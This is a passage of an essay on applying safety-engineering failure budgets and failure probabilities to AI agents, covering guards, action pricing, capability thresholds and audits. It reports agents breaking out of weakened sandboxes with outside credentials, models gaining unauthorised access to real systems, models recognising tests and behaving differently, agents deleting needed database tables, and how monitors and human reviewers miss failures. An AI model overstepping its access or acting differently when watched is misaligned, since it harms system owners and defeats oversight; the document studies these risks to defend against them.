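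permitted actions per year = tolerable harmful events per year ÷ (failure probability per action × failure probability of the guard)

A failure here is an attempt to do something harmful. The guard's failure probability (PFD) is the chance that it lets a harmful action through. Without a guard, the PFD is 1.

### From a tolerable frequency to a number of actions

Suppose a company can tolerate one harmful event in ten years, or 0.1 a year, and the agent attempts something harmful once in 1,000 actions. Without a guard, the agent may take 0.1 ÷ 0.001 = 100 actions a year, and a human has to approve any beyond that. An independent guard with a PFD of 0.01 raises the limit to 10,000 actions a year. The table shows other combinations for the same tolerable frequency.

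| Guard | Agent fails once in 100 actions | Once in 1,000 | Once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 a year | 100 a year | 1,000 a year |
| PFD 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| PFD 0.01 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| PFD 0.001 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

At 10,000 actions a year, the agent attempts about ten harmful ones, and the guard misses one every ten years on average. Each attempt is a demand on the guard, and staff can count these demands if they check which blocked actions were actually harmful. If the guard correctly blocks 20 in a year, the agent probably fails about twice as often as assumed, and the owner should cut its allowance to around 5,000 actions a year.

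The result also depends on whether the budget applies to each copy of the agent or to the whole company. If a company runs 1,000 copies and gives each a budget of one event in ten years, it should expect 100 events a year. If that budget covers the whole company, each copy may take only ten guarded actions a year.

An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day takes 365,000 a year. Without a guard, its failure probability must be below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per action. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 11 million trials without a failure, by the formula used earlier for software tests. The agent would need 30 years to take that many actions. A less busy agent would need fewer trials but would take just as long to complete them in normal use. Testers can finish sooner only by running many copies of the agent or using simulated tasks.

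A guard with a PFD of 0.01 greatly reduces the testing needed, because the agent's own failure probability can then be a hundred times higher. Showing that the agent meets this looser limit takes about 109,000 trials, and testing the guard takes another 299 harmful actions, all of which it must block. This reduction depends on the agent and the guard failing independently, which testing them separately cannot show.

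### A price for each action

The formula counts every harmful event equally, although a needless coupon costs far less than a deleted database. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes a budget that takes the size of the loss into account. A program between the agent and its tools sets a price for each proposed action and subtracts it from a fixed reserve. If the reserve is too small, the program carries out a less powerful substitute, the safe default. The type of action determines the substitute:

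| Type of action | Example | If the reserve is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | View an order | Goes ahead, since the price is zero |
| Add data | Save an internal note | Goes ahead, since the price is zero |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below a fixed cap | Goes ahead, since the price is zero |
| Change data | Update an address | The program records the change without making it |
| Destroy data | Delete a database table | The program logs the proposal |
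| Large payment | Issue a refund above the cap | The program drafts it for human approval |
| Commit to an outsider | Email a customer | The program passes it to a human |

The program estimates how much more loss the action could cause than its safe default, adds a margin for error, and deducts the total from the failure budget, even if the action turns out to be harmless. The agent has no passwords of its own, so it needs a signed token for each action. The token becomes invalid if the relevant data change after the program makes the estimate.

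The guarantee comes from adding up the chances that each price is too low. Suppose the agent takes 100 priced actions, and each price has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of being lower than the loss from its action. The chance that at least one of the 100 prices is too low is then at most 5%, even if the pricing errors are related. So with at least 95% probability, total losses never exceed the total deducted from the reserve.

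But the 5% applies to a single run. A company with 1,000 such runs a year could have up to 50 in which a price was too low. Limiting these to one run every ten years would require each price to be too low at most once in a million times, so the company would again need millions of trials. The guarantee also doesn't limit the loss when a price is too low. An action that ruins the company once in 10,000 times could have a price of zero and still satisfy the 1 in 2,000 condition. Chen's pricing method is meant to be conservative, but the guarantee alone doesn't rule out such a price.

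Chen has not yet tested whether the prices are high enough as often as they need to be. The experiments measured what share of an agent's proposed authority the program releases at each size of reserve, a curve called the authority frontier. They used simulated refund requests, published records of agents handling retail and airline customers, and 360 recorded runs in which three language models worked on a database. To release half the authority, the program needed a reserve of 289 units for refunds and 6,457 for the database, where some actions were irreversible.

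In the database tests, the budget abruptly stopped preventing losses as the reserve grew. With a reserve of up to 5,250 units, there were no losses. At 6,250 units the average loss was $227, and at 6,500 it was $947, close to the average of about $1,075 without any control. Deleting a table used roughly 6,400 units, so the 6,500-unit reserve was just enough to allow it, and 53% of the runs at that level carried out a destructive action. Because the budget limits only how much an agent can do, it can allow mistaken deletions as well as justified ones.

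Chen also ran three models live on two database tasks, five times each. With a reserve of 500 units, the program prevented all losses in all 30 runs. This shows that the control works as programmed, but it gives little evidence about whether each action was assigned the right number of units, because the harmful actions were assigned thousands, more than the reserve. With a reserve of 6,500 units, two of the models deleted a table that was still needed, and did so in all five runs. The third model did so in two.

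The most useful tests for a failure budget concerned what counts as one action. A $500 refund counted as 675 units, so a reserve of 500 blocked it. Ten $50 coupons were each below the cap and went through, counting as zero units. Chen closed this gap by adding up all payments to the same customer over a period and checking the total before paying any of them. In another test, an agent sent a command to delete a table through a general-purpose tool, and the program counted it as 230 units instead of 1,000. The fix was to read the command itself rather than rely on the tool's name. A limit of 10,000 actions a year would have the same weakness if an agent could pack several deletions into one command.

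### A probability for each kind of check

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) divide the protection into three checks in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three rooms and bring water if residents need it. Before the robot moves, the first check tests whether its plan follows the instructions and the home's rules. Once the sensors have observed the surroundings, the second tests whether conditions are within the range for which the robot is certified. If staff are carrying out a clinical procedure in one room, the robot must skip that room. The third check runs continuously and limits the robot's movements and force.

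Each check comes with a contract: if its assumption holds, it delivers its guarantee with a stated probability. The guarantee of one check is the assumption of the next, so the probability that the whole plan is safe is

P(safe) = P(first check holds) × P(second holds, given the first) × P(third holds, given both)

With the paper's illustrative figures, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857. The formula doesn't require the checks to fail independently, because the second and third probabilities already take the earlier checks into account.

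The tank's shutdown function and relief valve protect against the same overpressure, so both must fail for an accident to happen, and engineers multiply their failure probabilities. By contrast, the robot's three checks cover different dangers, so one failure is enough to let an unsafe plan through, and the failure probabilities roughly add up. If the checks fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time overall, the probability of a safe plan could be as low as 77%.

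Under the illustrative figures, the robot would have almost no authority to act. If every failure caused harm, a limit of one harmful event in ten years would allow 0.7 plans a year. Some failures would break a rule without causing harm. If only one in 1,000 failures caused harm, the robot could carry out about 700 plans a year, or two a day.

Bensalem and colleagues ran no experiments, and based these figures partly on published results for similar components and partly on assumption. The figures also contradict each other. A second formula, which starts from how often the checks fail together, gives 0.826 instead of 0.857, although both formulas are exact and should agree. The paper presents a third result, 0.830, as a lower bound, but the formula behind it gives an upper bound. The formula for P(safe) is still correct, but an owner can't use it until someone has measured the probabilities,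 and someone would have to measure them again whenever the developer replaced the underlying model.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three checks are necessary, because the information for each becomes available at a different time. They accept that a single component could run all three in sequence, but nobody could then audit them separately. This is a good reason to keep the checks apart if the owner wants a probability for each. The argument for three checks is less convincing for an agent that only issues refunds, since it has no movements or forces to control.

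### A limit per thousand requests

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) uses the term "failure budget" for a maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests, weighted by severity. A critical failure counts as three, a high-severity one as two, a medium one as one and a low one as half. The budget depends on the class of use, which legal, compliance, product and engineering staff are supposed to choose before they choose a model.

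| Class | Examples | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions, medical triage | 1 |
| Customer-facing | Customer service chatbot | 5 |
| Internal productivity | Internal search, document summaries | 20 |
| Experimental | Research prototypes | 100 |

In Bajaj's example, a credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical and one high-severity failure. Together these count as 5 weighted failures against an allowance of 100, so the assistant has used 5% of its budget. The paper's table lists 50% and a warning, which doesn't follow from the paper's formula.

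The four classes resemble integrity levels, but they are very lenient by industrial standards. The credit assistant's full budget allows 33 critical failures a month, or 400 a year. That is 4,000 times the limit of one event in ten years. Bajaj considers the strictest class consistent with financial regulation but doesn't derive it from a tolerable number of harmed customers.

This kind of budget also does not limit the agent's authority. If the number of requests doubles, so does the number of failures allowed. Like the PFD of a low-demand function, the budget describes quality, and it controls the frequency of harm only if the owner also limits the number of requests.

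Bajaj did not test the budgets. The paper's evidence is 50 incidents, of which 36 are real cases from public sources such as court documents and 14 are composites. No monitoring alert went off in 19 of the 36 real cases, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. These cases aren't a random sample, so the true share of unnoticed failures could be quite different. But only detected failures can be counted against a budget. If staff miss half of the failures, a system that seems to have used 60% of its budget has used 120%.

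### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

Policy discussions about AI have mostly concerned larger decisions than a single refund, such as whether a company should release a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limits on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm from the most capable general-purpose models, with examples from other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear industry's limits on the risk of death to a member of the public use the same figures as HSE's, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, but apply per plant-year.

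For an agent that runs around the clock, one harmful event in ten years is a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour, roughly 11,000 times the aviation limit. That rate may be acceptable for a wrong refund but not for an action that could kill a planeload of people.

When Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had instead published capability thresholds. These specify which model capabilities, for instance in biology or cyberattacks, require the company to add safety measures. Evaluators can test a capability directly, but estimating the risk also requires knowing who would misuse the model, how determined they are and how well society is prepared. Companies know more than governments about the models but less about the attackers, and past incidents provide little data.

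A capability threshold may be too strict or too lenient because it leaves out how likely the harm is. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first define how much risk it would accept (its risk thresholds), use that to help set its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk thresholds could play a more direct role if risk estimates became more reliable.

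A numeric budget is most credible for frequent actions with limited harm, where a shortage of data is much less of a problem. An agent that issues 1,000 refunds a day provides plenty of cases to check, and a wrong refund is usually easy to recognise. Nobody can collect 11 million trials of a biological attack, so any failure probability would rest on models and expert judgement.

Even there, someone has to list the harms before they can be counted. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that most AI-specific risk standards date from before general-purpose models and cover narrower systems. What a general-purpose model can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the systems it connects to, and they find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. For example, a budget that counts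 only wrong refunds would not limit how often an agent leaks customers' addresses.

### Borrowing the method along with the number

AI developers have already borrowed another tool from safety engineering, the safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that they left out much of the original method. Safety cases for AI models tend to justify release by showing that tests of the finished model found no dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the equipment goes out of service, and testing is only one part of it. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where the safety case merely confirms a decision already made.

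The same could happen to integrity levels. An AI company that borrowed only the PFD would leave out the rules on architecture and working methods. The company would need the rules on working methods most, because a trained model's errors are systematic failures.

Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should be flexible and fit its context. The same objection would apply to a standard table of permitted actions for AI agents. An agent's allowance would have to depend on its guard and tasks, just as the tank's integrity level depends on its plant.

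### Who would set and check the budget?

Setting a tolerable frequency of harm means deciding what other people have to accept, so Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to do it. The limits they cite for an accident that kills 1,000 people vary by country and industry, from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, so there is no single standard to copy. For AI agents, a regulator could set limits for serious harms and let companies decide how many wrong refunds they can afford, as plant owners do with lost production.

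The company would then estimate how often its agent and guard fail, and it would have a reason to estimate low. Lowering the estimated failure probability from 0.001 to 0.0005 doubles the agent's allowance, even if the agent has not improved. Koessler and colleagues note this incentive and suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest dividing an estimate among several people. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge only how much a model helps with acquiring the material and another only how much it helps with releasing it, so neither can easily steer the total. Fixing the limit in advance also prevents a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

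A company would have to state its failure budget before an outside assessor could check it. The assessor could then compare the agent's log with the records of the systems the agent acts on, to find actions that nobody counted. The assessor could also choose the 299 harmful actions for the guard's test, so that the company couldn't pick easy ones.

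## Do AI agents meet the conditions a failure budget depends on?

An agent's allowance depends on two failure probabilities, one for the agent and one for its guard. A failure probability is useful for the tank's shutdown valve because several conditions hold. Engineers know what counts as a demand and what the safe state is. The valve changes little from year to year, and its tests resemble real use. The relief valve mostly fails for different reasons than the shutdown valve, and staff can tell when the shutdown valve has failed. AI agents meet these conditions only partly, and how far depends heavily on the task.

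### What the measured rates mean

AI companies already measure how often agents overstep their limits. Many agents work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, tools and networks they can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests of Anthropic's models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

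The 3.1% is the share of cases in which the agent took advantage of a weakness in the sandbox, so it helps to estimate the demand rate. A PFD of 0.031 would be in the SIL 1 band, but this figure is not a PFD, because the protection here is the sandbox, which the testers had weakened on purpose. The 3.1% applies only to tasks where the sandbox has a hole and something useful lies outside. If one real task in 10,000 is like that, the agent would overstep about three times in a million tasks; if one in 100 is, about three times in 10,000. The test can't show which rate is closer to the truth.

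The rate also depends on what the testers count. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives agents routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and places something helpful outside them. The news article *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the test has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, and that the models ran without the released products' safeguards.

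| What the testers count | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside the sandbox, or trying to | – | – | 21% to 32% |
| Using something from outside without reasonable authorisation | 25.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

For the newest models, the failure rate is more than ten times as high under the first definition as under the second. According to 杨, Anthropic warns against reading any of these figures as the probability of harm in real use.

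### Demands and safe states

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that the classical definition of reliability, the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions, can yet apply to agents. For an agent, even "failure" is ambiguous. In one example, an airline's agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check, and the caller happens to be the right person. The mix of demands isn't fixed either, because an agent may encounter any web page, tool or instruction.

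This objection is strongest for general-purpose agents. An airline agent with a few tools has a much narrower range of actions, and its owner can define a demand on the guard precisely, for example as an attempt to refund more than the customer paid. This distinction fits the test results of Rabanser and colleagues, in which reliability over two years of new models improved moderately on structured customer service tasks and hardly at all on open-ended ones.

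Many agent tasks also have an obvious safe state, which is to do nothing. If the guard blocks a refund, the money stays where it is and a person can pay it later. Stopping halfway is more dangerous. An agent moving a customer to another flight might cancel the old booking before the guard blocks the new one. Designers can avoid this by making both steps take effect together or not at all, as databases commonly do, but this works only within systems they control, and it can't undo an email that a customer has already read.

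### An agent that keeps changing

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Their twelve measures cover four qualities:

| Quality | What the measures show |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds after tool faults, format changes or rewording |
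| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The overall reliability score leaves out safety, because an average would hide rare but severe failures, so it can't be used as a PFD.

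The main measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs of a task. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. All the models scored low, even with deliberate randomness turned off wherever possible.

A failure budget can allow for an agent's inconsistency, as it does for valves that fail at random, because the calculation only requires a stable probability of failure. An agent that fails at random may also succeed on a second attempt, whereas one that always fails the same task has a systematic fault.

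Sensitivity to wording is a bigger problem. Many of the models did worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning. An agent's failure rate therefore depends on how customers write, so it can shift when the customers change, even if the agent does not.

Updates can change the rate much more. In Anthropic's sandbox test, unauthorised use fell by half from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, and then to at most 1.6%. Instructions that described the sandbox and its rules also made agents reach outside it 68% to 96% less often (a factor of 3 to 25). All these changes were improvements, but they show that one version's record is a poor guide to the next version's rate.

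A company needs about 30,000 actions without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 actions. At 1,000 actions a day, that takes a month. If the company changes the model or the instructions every few weeks, it never finishes the count. It can freeze both, but the websites and databases the agent uses will keep changing.

### Tests that the model recognises

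The formula for failure-free tests assumes that the tests are a random sample of real demands. This assumption fails if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The evaluation company Apollo Research saw so much of this suspicion in the earlier Claude 4.6 that it didn't consider its own tests reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions.

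Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them. Normally, 299 tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 0.01. Here only the 30 or so tests that the agent doesn't recognise provide evidence, so the upper limit on its failure probability is about 0.1. The testers could compensate by running ten times as many tests if they knew the 90% figure, but they only see the suspicions the agent expresses. If the agent recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough.

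A model can also make the opposite error and mistake real systems for a simulation, in which case it may take actions it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

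Benchmarks are also small for this purpose. Running the 26 airline tasks five times each without a failure, 130 runs in all, would show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below 2.3%, or below 11% if repeating a task reveals nothing new.

A company can avoid most of these problems by checking a random sample of the agent's real work. If staff choose which refunds to review after the agent has issued them, the agent can't tell which ones they will pick, and the sample reflects the mix of cases the agent actually handles. This works for frequent mistakes that are cheap to correct, but not for a rare disaster, because the first failure in the sample would be the disaster itself.

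### Layers that share a weakness

A second layer of protection adds most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this argument to defend imperfect AI assistants in laboratories. Radpour assumes that a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI assistant misses 30%, then multiplies the two rates as if the errors were independent, which means that together they miss only 6%. If the assistant overlooked everything the researcher overlooked, they would still miss 20%. Radpour accepts that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, such as when people defer to a wrong answer from the AI.

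Independence is even harder to assume when one AI model guards another. Both may have learned from much of the same text, and both may read the same misleading web page. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common type of violation for all the models, even though the models came from three companies. This suggests that the models have similar weak spots, though it doesn't show that they fail on the same cases.

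The overlap acts like the beta factor for two valves. In the earlier example, an agent attempts something harmful once in 1,000 actions. If one in ten of these attempts comes from a misunderstanding that the guard shares, a guard that otherwise has a PFD of 0.01 misses about 11% of them, and the allowance falls from 10,000 actions a year to about 920. Improving the guard in other ways would hardly help, because the shared misunderstandings cause most of the misses.

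Testing the guard on invented harmful actions might not reveal this overlap, so the tests also need to include mistakes the agent has actually made.

### People who approve almost everything

Human approval is another layer, but people tire of it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

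The 93% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests were probably fine. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. The fall in attention is a better reason for concern, as it is when safety functions trip too often.

Radpour assumes that a rested person misses 20% of hazards and a tired person on a night shift misses 50%. As PFDs, both figures are too high even for SIL 1. At those rates, the example agent could take up to 500 actions a year if a rested person had to approve each one, 200 if a tired person did, and 100 with no guard. An owner who wants people to stay attentive should ask them to approve only the actions that could do the most damage.

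### Failures that nobody notices

Even a deliberate search for failures can miss some. After the incidents with real systems, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the model did, and found three cases. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs where the model also had internet access. In August 2026, staff found a fourth case in that set, dating from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

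The failure rate depends greatly on which transcripts are included. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The larger set probably includes a great many transcripts in which the model could not reach a real system, so the second rate is a poor measure of how the model behaves when it can.

The wider search reassuringly found all four known cases again, but this shows with 95% confidence only that such a search finds more than 47% of similar cases. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it may have shared some blind spots with the models it was checking.

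Agents could help if they recognised their own mistakes, as a sensor's self-tests detect some of its faults. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. In recent models, average confidence matches the success rate better than before. But if an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one, the two match perfectly, yet its ratings don't show which results are wrong. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures mostly improved on the airline tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models were worse.

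Even experts can disagree about what counts as a failure. Other researchers found errors, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks, leaving only 26.

### A budget for the guard instead

Most of these difficulties concern the agent, so an owner can avoid many of them by relying on a simple guard. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies symbolic guardrails, which are ordinary code that checks an action against a fixed rule before the agent takes it. For example, an airline may forbid its agent from cancelling a flight that the customer has already taken. The agent may break this rule if it is only in the agent's instructions, but a check in the booking system blocks the cancellation.

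Hong and colleagues examined the rules in three benchmarks for agents with a specific job, such as airline customer service. Code could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly of the values that the agent passes to a tool. When the rules were only in the instructions, agents in 20% to 78% of tasks broke rules that code could have enforced. A better model reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. In one benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 lowered the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%.

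The guardrails eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before, possibly because a blocked agent gets clear feedback and can try a permitted alternative. Without the block, it might have finished with the wrong result.

A check of this kind also suits a failure budget. Its code stays the same when the developer updates the model, and it handles a test the same way as a real request. It can log every action it blocks, so staff can count demands. Feakins and colleagues ask that safety cases rest on a system's design as well as its test results, and an owner can do this much more easily for a short program than for a large trained model.

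A guard protects only against actions that its rules cover. If harmful attempts were spread evenly over all the requirements, a guard that perfectly enforced 74% of the requirements would miss 26% of the attempts. Its PFD would be 0.26, so the example agent's allowance would rise only from 100 actions a year to about 385. The owner would gain far more by removing the tools that the unenforced requirements concern, or by requiring human approval to use them.

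Someone also has to write rules precise enough for a guard to check. Of 80 agent security and safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% stated no requirements and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". Even a precise rule can be wrong, as the tank's noise filter was.

### Limiting the size of the harm

The owner can also limit how much damage the agent can do, which Anthropic calls capping the "blast radius". Suppose a payment system refuses any refund above $50 and stops after 100 refunds a day. The agent can then lose at most $5,000 a day, or $35,000 between checks if staff look at the account once a week. This limit holds however often the agent fails, as long as the payment system enforces it and the agent has no other way to spend money.

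Companies tend to loosen such caps as agents become more useful. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that this level of access is now routine. A company that raises a cap for convenience should recalculate the possible loss, just as a plant should recalculate the PFD when it postpones a test.

Several weaker protections can also be effective together. 杨 reports that Anthropic combined clear instructions, a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and an automatic check of each command. Unauthorised use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. If each model faced 1,700 scenarios, a result of zero shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.18%, but only for scenarios like these. Anthropic says these measures don't replace a properly configured sandbox.

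Some researchers want to calculate firm upper limits on how likely an AI system is to cause harm, comparable to those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Current methods can't do this for the most capable models. A more modest goal is to prove properties of the code around the model, for instance that no sequence of requests can exceed the daily refund limit.

### Tasks without a simple check

A budget of this kind needs both a rule that simple software can check and a safe state. These invented examples show how much tasks differ:

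| Task | Rule that simple software can check | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Issue refunds | The refund is no larger than the payment, and the daily total is below a cap | The money stays in the account |
| Cancel bookings | The customer hasn't flown yet and has confirmed | The booking stays as it is |
| Delete old files | The files are in a permitted folder and have a backup | The files stay where they are |
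| Answer legal questions | None that shows whether the advice is right | No answer, or referral to a lawyer |
| Write security software | Some tests, but none that finds every weakness | Nobody installs the program |
| Run a chemical reaction that must not stop early | Limits on temperature and pressure | None during part of the reaction |

The first three tasks suit a numeric budget. For legal advice, the safe state is easy to define, but no simple program can detect when the agent should enter it. For the reaction, the guard can detect the danger but has no harmless action to take. Engineers would need to provide one, such as emergency cooling, before giving the agent control.

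For legal advice and security software, a company can still limit how much work the agent does and have experts review it. The limit would depend on estimates of how often the agent is wrong and how often the experts catch its mistakes. The company could improve both estimates by having other experts recheck a random sample, but a weakness in a security program might go undetected until an attacker used it.
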